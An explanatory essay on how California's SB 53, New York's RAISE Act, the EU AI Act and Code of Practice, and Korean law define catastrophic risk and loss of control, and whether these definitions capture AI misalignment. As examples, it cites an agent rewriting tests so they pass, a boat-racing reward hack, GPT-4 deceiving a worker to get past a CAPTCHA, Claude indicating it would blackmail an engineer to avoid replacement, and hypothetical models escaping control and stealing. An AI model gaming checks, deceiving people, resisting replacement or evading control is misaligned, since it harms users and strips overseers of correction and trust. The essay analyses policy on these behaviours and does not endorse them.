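# Catastrophic risk and loss of control in frontier-AI law, and whether they capture misalignment

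## Alignment, misalignment and how a legal definition works

Frontier-AI law consists of the statutes, regulations and official codes that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The main examples are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act; the European Union's AI Act, with a Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply; and South Korea's AI Basic Act.

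AI safety researchers often describe the danger from frontier models in terms of alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour follows the intentions or values it should serve. Legislators have mostly used other terms. They define a catastrophic risk, a loss of control, or a model that evades its developer, and then require developers to assess, publish or report whatever falls under the definition. Whether a misaligned model falls under it depends on the wording and on what one means by "misaligned".

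### Alignment and the concepts next to it

Alignment has two common senses. A model is aligned with human intent when it does what the people directing it want, including what they did not think to spell out. It is aligned with human values when its conduct respects what people more generally consider right or important. The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate entries, and gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of the second.

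For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, to make a failing set of tests pass. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program works. Instead of fixing the fault, the agent might rewrite the tests so that they check nothing. Every test would then pass, and the agent would have followed the instruction literally, but it would have acted against the programmer's intent, which was to get the main program working.

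Now suppose the programmer wants the agent to remove the meaningful checks from the tests so that a faulty insulin pump passes inspection. An agent that does this is aligned with the programmer's intent but badly misaligned with most people's values. It may also be acting against the intent of the company that built it. Someone therefore has to decide whose intent counts. The Code refers to "human intent" without specifying whose, and its glossary has no entry for misalignment.

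Misalignment, in the sense that matters for these laws, is a model's tendency to act against those intentions or values, whether or not harm has followed. One gutted test may be a fluke, but an agent that guts the tests in one run out of twenty has a tendency, even if the programmer catches every instance. The Code calls such a tendency a "propensity" and lists it separately from capabilities, which are what a model is able to do. Any agent with permission to edit files is capable of rewriting a test, and an evaluator can confirm this by telling it to rewrite one and watching it succeed. To establish the propensity, she has to leave out that instruction and count how often the agent does it anyway.

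*Risk Areas*, a web page that classifies the dangers of advanced AI, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The programmer with the insulin pump fits this definition. The page defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. This is narrower than defining misalignment as a tendency, because it requires both knowledge and harm. Under this definition, the agent that removes the checks from a hobby project's tests, where the result matters little, might not count as misaligned. The broader sense seems more useful for testing a law meant to catch problems before they cause harm.

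Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A programmer who notices the gutted tests, restores them and stops the agent is still in control. She would lose control if the agent copied itself to a machine that nobody could reach and kept running there. The Code names misalignment as one cause of loss of control, but operators can also lose control of a well-behaved agent by locking themselves out of their own servers.

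In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the research organisation Apollo Research count SB 53 and the European Code among several recent legal frameworks that address loss of control. They say policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of what the term means. SB 53 uses the term without defining it.

Finally, a catastrophe is an outcome, measured in deaths, injuries or money. The gutted tests might let a fault into a hospital's dosing software and kill patients, or they might remain in an abandoned project and harm no one, but the tendency behind both cases is the same. A model can also contribute to a catastrophe while doing exactly what its user wants, for instance by helping him make a weapon. A law that defines its subject by outcome will therefore cover some conduct that has nothing to do with misalignment and miss much misalignment that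 has not yet hurt anyone.

### How a definition gets its effect

A definition in a statute has an effect only when another provision uses the defined term to state a duty. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, contains the enacted text of SB 53. The law's two main terms are "catastrophic risk", roughly a risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident of a listed kind, and "critical safety incident", an event that a developer must report.

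Several duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits these risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against an employee responsible for safety incidents who discloses a substantial danger arising from such a risk. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident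 poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a large developer fails to publish, report or follow its framework, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The developer of the coding agent discussed earlier might find in its own logs that the agent strips the checks out of the tests in one run out of twenty. SB 53 attaches no consequence to that finding in itself. The developer has to report it only if it bears on a catastrophic risk or amounts to a critical safety incident. But if the developer has committed in its own framework to tracking this sort of behaviour, failing to do so breaches the framework, and the statute penalises that breach.

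The same term can also cover different events depending on the duty it applies to. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" once for its reporting duty and again for its employee protections. The reporting definition covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model does) only if it results in death or bodily injury. The employee-protection definition also covers tampering or theft that results in property damage.

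### Statutes, recitals, codes and notices

The legal effect of a word depends on the kind of text it appears in. Statutes are binding, as are EU regulations such as the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. But only the operative provisions of a statute create duties. American statutes often open with findings, which explain the legislature's reasons but don't oblige developers to do anything. California's findings mention loss of control, alongside hacking and biological attacks, as a risk that advanced AI might pose. The parallel finding in New York, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), refers only to "catastrophic risks" and gives no examples.

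The European counterpart of a finding is a recital. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page about the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, explains that a recital is not binding by itself, but that courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles. The Code, for example, cites recital 110 of the AI Act among its grounds for the list of risks that every signatory must examine. SB 53 includes an instruction to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which probably gives California's findings similar indirect weight.

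A code of practice carries less legal weight than a statute but more than a recital. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as adequate for demonstrating compliance with the Act. A developer that signs can use the Code to show the regulator how it meets its obligations. One that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the Commission's list of signatories, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The word "misalignment" in the Code is therefore part of a commitment that only some developers have made. Even for signatories, adherence is not conclusive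 evidence of compliance, and where the Code and the Act define a term differently, the Act prevails.

In South Korea, the National Assembly passes an act, a presidential decree fills in what the act leaves open, and a ministry can then issue a notice with the technical detail. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the statutory list of "high-impact" uses of AI ends with a clause that lets a presidential decree add further areas. A ministerial notice ranks lowest and is the easiest to change, and it may well be the text that a compliance officer consults most.

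In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act may adopt rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would facilitate safety and transparency. In principle, it could use these powers to create a duty to report misaligned behaviour without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53.

### Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

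These definitions apply only to models that the law covers. Both state laws draw the line by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They define a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part.

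A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a fragment of a word in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would need a little under four months. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications also count towards the total, so a developer can cross the threshold after the original training run has ended.

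Developers can estimate in advance how many operations they will use. SB 53 lists this as a consideration for future revisions of the threshold, along with whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. But compute is an input that correlates only loosely with capability and provides almost no information about propensity, so two models on either side of the line may tamper with tests equally often. The California legislature concedes part of this in its findings, acknowledging that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That mandate does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident".

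A second test, based on revenue, assigns the heavier duties to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York first used the same compute figure plus a requirement that the training compute had cost more than $100 million, then adopted California's version.

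The AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It ties this term to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. As adopted in 2024, the Act uses compute as a proxy and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

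### The four regimes side by side

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendment that finalized it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). In Europe, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could begin to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement starts a year after that, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

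| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| **Legal force** | Statute | Statute, with power to make rules | Act binding; Code voluntary | Statute, with decree and ministerial notice |
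| **Regulator** | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Operators of AI systems above a computing threshold, and of high-impact AI |
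| **Key defined term** | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk | High-impact AI |
| **"Alignment" or "misalignment" in the AI sense** | No | No | Yes, in the Code | Not in the purpose clause or the definition of high-impact AI |

The last row is based on the words each text uses. SB 53 uses the verb "align" twice, both times in its ordinary sense. One use is in a finding that policymakers can "align incentives", and the other is in an instruction that the Department of Technology's recommendations should align with a federal definition where one exists. New York copied that finding almost word for word but left out the phrase about incentives, so the amended RAISE Act contains no form of the word. The Code's safety and security chapter uses "misalignment" three times, twice in the list of propensities and once in the description of loss of control.

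Searching these texts for the word "misalignment" is not enough to show whether they cover it. Both state laws count some cases of a model deceiving its own developer as critical safety incidents, and a model that does so to subvert monitoring is misaligned by almost any definition. The Code names misalignment as a possible source of risk that a signatory must take into account when working out what its model might do, but does not prohibit misalignment itself.

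## Where the statutory wording came from

Most of SB 53's phrases about control had appeared in other documents before the California legislature passed the bill in September 2025. One of those documents, an international declaration from 2023, mentioned alignment.

### The Bletchley Declaration and Executive Order 14110

At a summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park in November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the passage on the most capable models, the signatories warned of risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They attributed these risks partly to capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" (both quoted in Out-Law News, a legal news service).

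This phrase describes the risk as an issue of control. The last six words, which mention alignment, only indicate what kind, so a summary can leave them out. Julia Lopez, a British member of parliament, did so the next day, when she summarised the agreement as recognising risks from misuse or "unintended issues of control of frontier AI". *The Bletchley Declaration* itself omits alignment from its paragraph on developers' responsibilities, which encourages companies to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control". Fortune (2023) did highlight "alignment with human intent" in its report on the summit. The full phrase reached European law almost intact, in recital 110 of the AI Act, but neither California nor New York adopted it.

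American drafters could also draw on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. The order required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the federal government on their training and safety tests. It defined these as large, broadly trained models that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. Its examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

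The order described deception as a capability, so a model could meet the definition without any propensity to deceive. The wording also does not specify who must do the evading, so a model that helped a fraudster hide his accounts from inspectors might count. SB 53 is clearer on this point because it refers to a frontier model evading the control of its own developer or user.

The order also set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and both the number and the phrase appear again in California's bills. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

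### SB 1047 and conduct without human oversight

Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and required them to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The bill's definition of critical harm contained nothing about evading control. For models that act on their own, Wiener compared the model's conduct to a human crime, and he and the committees revised this comparison several times. In April 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill applied if a model "autonomously engages in" conduct that would be a crime for a person and causes at least $500 million in damage as a result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB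 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis written to brief members before a vote, gives the version as of June. The harm could now also be mass casualties, and the conduct had to be a serious or violent felony if a human did it "with the requisite mental state". The version that passed dropped "autonomously" and instead required the model to act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024). SB 53 uses the same phrase, with "no meaningful" in place of "limited".

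The change from "autonomously" to "limited human oversight" probably matters more than it looks. Investigators can use logs and staff rotas to reconstruct how people oversaw a model, whereas engineers disagree about how to measure the model's autonomy. The comparison with a human criminal has a similar advantage. A court only has to ask what a person would have been guilty of for doing the same thing, without deciding what the model intended or whose intentions it should have followed.

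The drawback is that the test has little to do with alignment. An agent that commits a large theft because its user told it to, and then works unsupervised, meets the test as easily as an agent that thought of the theft itself. A coding agent that strips the checks out of a software test suite without telling anyone commits no theft or assault, so this part of the definition would usually not cover it.

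The June amendments also changed how the bill described a model's part in causing harm. Until then, "hazardous capability" had meant a model's capability "to be used to enable" one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without the model, which assumed that a person was using the model as a tool. The Assembly Committee pointed out that an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree might fall outside the bill, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee's amendments replaced the phrase with harms "caused or enabled by" a model, which included harms the model itself caused. They also narrowed the exception so that it covered only information that is publicly accessible elsewhere.

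SB 1047 came closest to covering misalignment in its definition of an "artificial intelligence safety incident", which a developer would have had to report within 72 hours. One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The incident did not have to involve injury or deception. A developer would have had to report an agent that began probing a power company's network unasked, even if an engineer stopped it within the hour, provided the probing demonstrably increased the risk of a serious attack.

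"At the request of a user" is a rough substitute for human intent, and it fails in some familiar cases. If the programmer asks for passing tests and the agent deletes the checks, a developer's lawyer could argue that the agent did what the user requested. If an agent sabotages an insulin pump because a user asked it to, that is not an incident of this kind, although another part of the definition covered unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm. Still, the provision addressed models departing from what people had asked of them, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

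SB 53 dropped two other parts of SB 1047. SB 1047's definition of critical harm ended with a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity, whereas SB 53's list of incidents is closed. SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed amendments in July 2025 that would have reduced this to a duty to disclose whether they could do so, but the enacted law includes neither the requirement nor the disclosure duty.

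### "Loss of control" and "malfunctions"

In the committee papers on SB 1047, the phrase "loss of control" comes from open letters. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a March 2023 letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The Assembly Committee later reprinted that passage. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 letter from current and former employees of AI companies, listed dangers of the technology up to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The Assembly Committee opened its analysis with this letter and repeated the phrase "loss of control" when it called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight. It did not define the phrase, and the bill's definitions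 of critical harm and safety incident did not include it.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues) appeared in June 2025. In his July 2025 statement supporting SB 53, printed in the Assembly Committee's analysis, Wiener quoted the report on the growing evidence of severe harms such as "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control".

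SB 53's findings follow this closely. In AGORA's copy of the enacted text, the legislature notes a concern that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", giving as examples "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The findings fairly clearly draw on the report, because they list the examples in the same order and cite it by name. They do not say which example belongs to which category, but hacking and biological attacks are obviously malicious uses, so loss of control must be the malfunction.

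The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025), explicitly classifies loss of control as a malfunction, alongside bias and false statements. The committee took its categories from the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The committee wrote that malfunctions occur when people use a model as intended and it causes harm anyway, because of "a misalignment between the model's functionality and its intended purpose". On this account, misalignment is what makes something a malfunction, but the legislature kept the category without using the word "misalignment".

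"Malfunction" is an awkward name for it, though, as the committee's own example shows. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, once worked on a program that taught itself to play a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle a harbour collecting power-ups, ramming other boats and catching fire as it went, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Nothing in the program had broken. It did very well at its goal, a high score, but its designers had wanted something else. The committee compared it to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", and warned that "such misalignment could prove catastrophic" as AI takes on critical roles.

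The committee did not keep to this classification either. Its next paragraph begins "Beyond malfunctions" and turns to models that evade human oversight. The examples include a test in which GPT-4 told a human worker that it was vision-impaired to get him to solve a puzzle designed to block bots, and an experiment in which Claude indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. The July draft of SB 53 also separated the two, requiring developers to describe how they test for risk from malfunctions, misuse, and models evading control. A reader relying on the finding alone would therefore classify evasion as a malfunction, although the drafters at one point treated them separately.

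The California Report warned, in a passage that the Assembly Committee quoted, that capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", including "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This describes misalignment without using the word. SB 53 repeats the phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms" in its rules on internal use, which require a large developer to describe how it manages the risk of a model doing this.

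### Which phrases survived

| Earlier phrase | Where it appeared | What became of it | "Alignment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Recital 110 of the EU AI Act; neither state law | Kept in the recital; already missing from the Declaration's paragraph on developers |
| "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Similar wording in SB 53, which treats evasion and deception separately | Never in the definition |
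| Criminal conduct with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53, with "no meaningful" for "limited" | Never in the definition |
| "behavior other than at the request of a user" | SB 1047, 2024 | No law | Absent, though close in meaning |
| "loss of control" | California Report, 2025, and earlier open letters | SB 53's findings and its list of reportable incidents | In the committee's explanation; dropped from the law |
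| "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | California Report, 2025 | SB 53's rules on internal use | Absent from the passage the committee quoted |

Some of these connections are better documented than others. The Assembly Committee wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the California Report. It did not mention Executive Order 14110 there, so the link to the order rests on a strong resemblance between the texts. The July 2025 draft listed four dangerous capabilities, and three of them (weapons, cyberattacks and evading control) match the executive order's examples, in the same sequence. The fourth is SB 1047's comparison with human crimes. But these ideas were common among people working on AI policy by then, and Wiener's staff could have found them elsewhere.

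### Whether anyone explained the omission

None of the three Assembly analyses gives a reason for leaving alignment out of the bills, and neither do Wiener's statements in them. The September analysis lists thirteen ways he had narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, such as dropping independent audits and limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Alignment is not on the list, and he could not have dropped it in those amendments because the July definitions did not include the word. The analyses therefore show that the word is absent, but not that anyone decided to avoid it. Wiener, the groups that sponsored the bills or a witness at a hearing may have given a reason elsewhere.

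Lawmakers probably knew about alignment when they chose the wording. In 2018 the legislature endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI research. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which the Assembly Committee quoted at length, said the principles aimed, among other things, to "align human values with innovation" and "maintain human control over AI". Wiener wrote in 2024 that a public computing cluster would "help align large-scale AI systems with the values and needs of California communities". One of the sponsors of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the Assembly Committee took the story of the boat race from a book called *The Alignment Problem*.

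The California Report advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The Assembly Committee argued that each risk listed in SB 53 meets this standard, because frontier models can "commit crimes, deceive users, or evade control in ways that previous technologies could not". But misalignment would also meet it, since a search engine has no comparable tendency to deceive the company that runs it. The standard therefore doesn't explain why SB 53 leaves misalignment off the list.

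The revisions to SB 1047 suggest a more ordinary explanation for the wording, although none of these papers offers it. From one draft to the next, the language on autonomous conduct moved towards things an official could establish from evidence, such as how much supervision a model had. "Misalignment" would have been harder to establish. The Assembly Committee used the term both for false statements by chatbots and for the boat that did not finish its race, so a statute that attached penalties to misalignment would have had to specify which of these it meant and whose intent the model had failed to follow.

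## Catastrophic risk as a threshold of harm in California and New York

California built SB 53 around the term "catastrophic risk". The definition is in section 22757.11(c), which AGORA reprints with the rest of the law. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

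- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Three exclusions follow, for publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity and some harms that involve other software.

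A risk counts only if it meets every part of the definition. The statute requires the harm to come about through the listed conduct. An agent that escapes its developer's control but could not foreseeably do great damage therefore falls outside the definition, as does a disaster that kills thousands of people by a route that is not on the list. *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, instead presents the harm threshold and the kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, any model that could evade its developer would pose a catastrophic risk, even if it could hurt nobody.

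### The elements of the definition

The definition concerns a risk, so it can apply before anyone is hurt. A developer might find in testing that its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. That is a catastrophic risk if a mass poisoning is foreseeable and the chance of one is material. SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material" or attach a probability to either, so a developer that estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster has to decide for itself whether that is material.

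The foreseeability requirement gives developers an incentive not to test for misalignment. A tendency is hard to foresee if nobody has looked for it, but a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable once it has appeared in the company's own logs. A developer that tests its models more thoroughly may therefore have to disclose more risks.

The model does not have to be the only cause of the harm. A terrorist who follows its instructions, or a hospital that installs it carelessly, can also contribute. "Deployment" means making the model available to third parties, while "use" is broad enough to include the developer's in-house use. "Storage" presumably covers the risk of someone stealing the weights from a server.

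A harm meets the threshold if it exceeds either the casualty figure or the damage figure. An incident that kills exactly 50 people and destroys exactly $1 billion in property exceeds neither. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection left out the injuries in September 2025 when it summarised the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

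Property can be tangible or intangible, so it should include stolen money and probably destroyed data. A separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a $50 billion fall in a company's share price after news of an incident would not count. It is less clear whether wages and sales lost during a long blackout count. The July 2025 draft, which the committee analysed that month, covered damage to "rights in money or property", and the enacted phrase, "damage to, or loss of, property", may be narrower.

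The legislature also narrowed the list of conduct after July. The draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whoever was directing it. The enacted version requires the model to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model as a skilled assistant, checked each step, and did $5 billion of damage to a power grid, the model's help would probably not bring the attack within the definition.

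The draft also included any serious or violent felony, whereas the final list has only four crimes, and carelessness is not one of them. Suppose an unsupervised model runs the dosing software for a group of hospitals and kills 120 patients by mistake. A person who did the same might be guilty of manslaughter, but probably not of murder or assault, which generally require a more culpable state of mind. SB 1047 at one stage addressed this with the phrase "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 has no equivalent, so a court would have to decide what state of mind the hypothetical human had. If the model had poisoned the patients deliberately, in whatever sense a model can, the case for calling it murder would be much stronger. This part of the definition therefore covers some of the worst misaligned behaviour but not equally deadly mistakes.

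The exclusions matter less. A developer is not responsible for the risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form", such as a reaction described in any chemistry textbook. The public source cannot be a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot. The exclusion probably doesn't cover a model that assembles scattered papers into a working recipe either. The Assembly Committee emphasized that difference, contrasting a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that could explain how to manufacture a new one.

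The exclusion for lawful federal government activity would cover a lawful military strike planned with a frontier model. If the model then chose its own targets against orders, it is unclear whether the strike would still count as government activity. Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

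### Thirty thefts and a single incident

Suppose many companies use the same frontier model to manage their payments, and the model tends to divert money into accounts it has opened for itself. Over a year, it steals $40 million from each of 30 companies, with nobody supervising it. The thefts are unconnected because a separate copy of the model works for each company, and the copies do not communicate.

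total loss = 30 × $40 million = $1.2 billion

largest single loss = $40 million, or 4% of the threshold

Each theft meets the requirements about conduct and oversight, and the total is above $1 billion, but no single incident comes close to that amount. A developer that foresaw this exact pattern would therefore still not have foreseen a catastrophic risk as the term is defined. If the model instead stole $1.1 billion from one company in one transfer, the definition would apply, even though the total loss would be smaller.

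The answer changes if at least 26 of the thefts count as one incident, because 26 thefts total $1.04 billion. Linking 25 gives exactly $1 billion, which is not enough. SB 53 does not define "incident", and the drafting history favours the developer. The July draft referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted law keeps only "single incident". A developer's lawyer would argue that the legislature removed the language that would have covered a series of thefts.

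California's Attorney General could point out that the legislature told courts to construe the law liberally, and that the harm only has to *arise from* a single incident, so one incident can have many victims. If an agent releases a computer worm that empties accounts at 30 banks, it has arguably carried out one cyberattack, even if the losses build up over several weeks. Thirty copies of a model that agree on a plan and divide up the targets are a harder case, but a court might well treat the plan as one incident.

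The Attorney General could also link the thefts if a single copy of the model escaped from its developer's servers and then robbed all 30 companies. Evading control is itself on the list of conduct, so the Attorney General could argue that the escape was the incident and that every later loss arose from it. The developer would respond that each theft was a separate incident. The Attorney General seems to have the better argument, because the thefts could not have happened without the escape.

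In the original example, nobody can identify an escape or a plan. The 30 thefts are linked by the model's tendency to steal, which came from its training, and a tendency is not an incident in any ordinary sense. This is a considerable gap if the aim is to cover misalignment. Copies of a model share its tendencies, so a misaligned model with many customers may well do its damage through many separate incidents.

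### New York's two definitions

New York began with a different term, "critical harm". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The legislature approved the bill, known as the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025).

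Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, 2026), but the March 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the original article. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's definition of "catastrophic risk" almost word for word, including the exclusions, and a separate section again leaves out losses of equity value.

Illinois has since adopted the definition through SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The enacted text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same harm thresholds, conduct, exclusions and rule on equity. According to Capitol News Illinois (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40%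 of the American AI market, which would make this definition close to a national standard.

| | SB 53, July 2025 draft | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Enacted SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Term** | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| **Deaths or serious injuries** | More than 100 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| **Financial harm** | More than $1 billion, to rights in money or property | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, to property |
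| **Number of events** | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | No limit | One incident |
| **Cyberattacks** | Carrying out or assisting | Only as a crime with no meaningful human intervention | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
| **Other crimes** | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
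| **Evading control** | Listed | Not listed as a route to harm | Listed |

New York's original bill would probably have covered the 30 thefts, because it had no single-incident limit and theft is a crime that requires intent. It might also have covered the dosing software that killed 120 patients, if the mistake amounted to gross negligence. The amendment removed both possibilities, but it also halved the casualty threshold and made evading control one of the listed routes to harm. The original bill mentioned evasion only as something a developer had to test for.

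The original bill set extra conditions for harm that a person used the model to cause. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum describes "probable consequence" as a general requirement of the bill, but it applied only to harm from "an intervening human actor", so a developer could not have used it to escape responsibility for a model that stole money by itself.

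Like SB 1047, the June bill required developers to report incidents in which a model acted "other than at the request of a user". That phrase became law in New York in December 2025, but the March amendment repealed it.

### The duties that use the term

The most important change in New York was to developers' duties. The original bill would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended Act removes the prohibition and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Like SB 53, it mostly requires developers to describe and disclose catastrophic risks.

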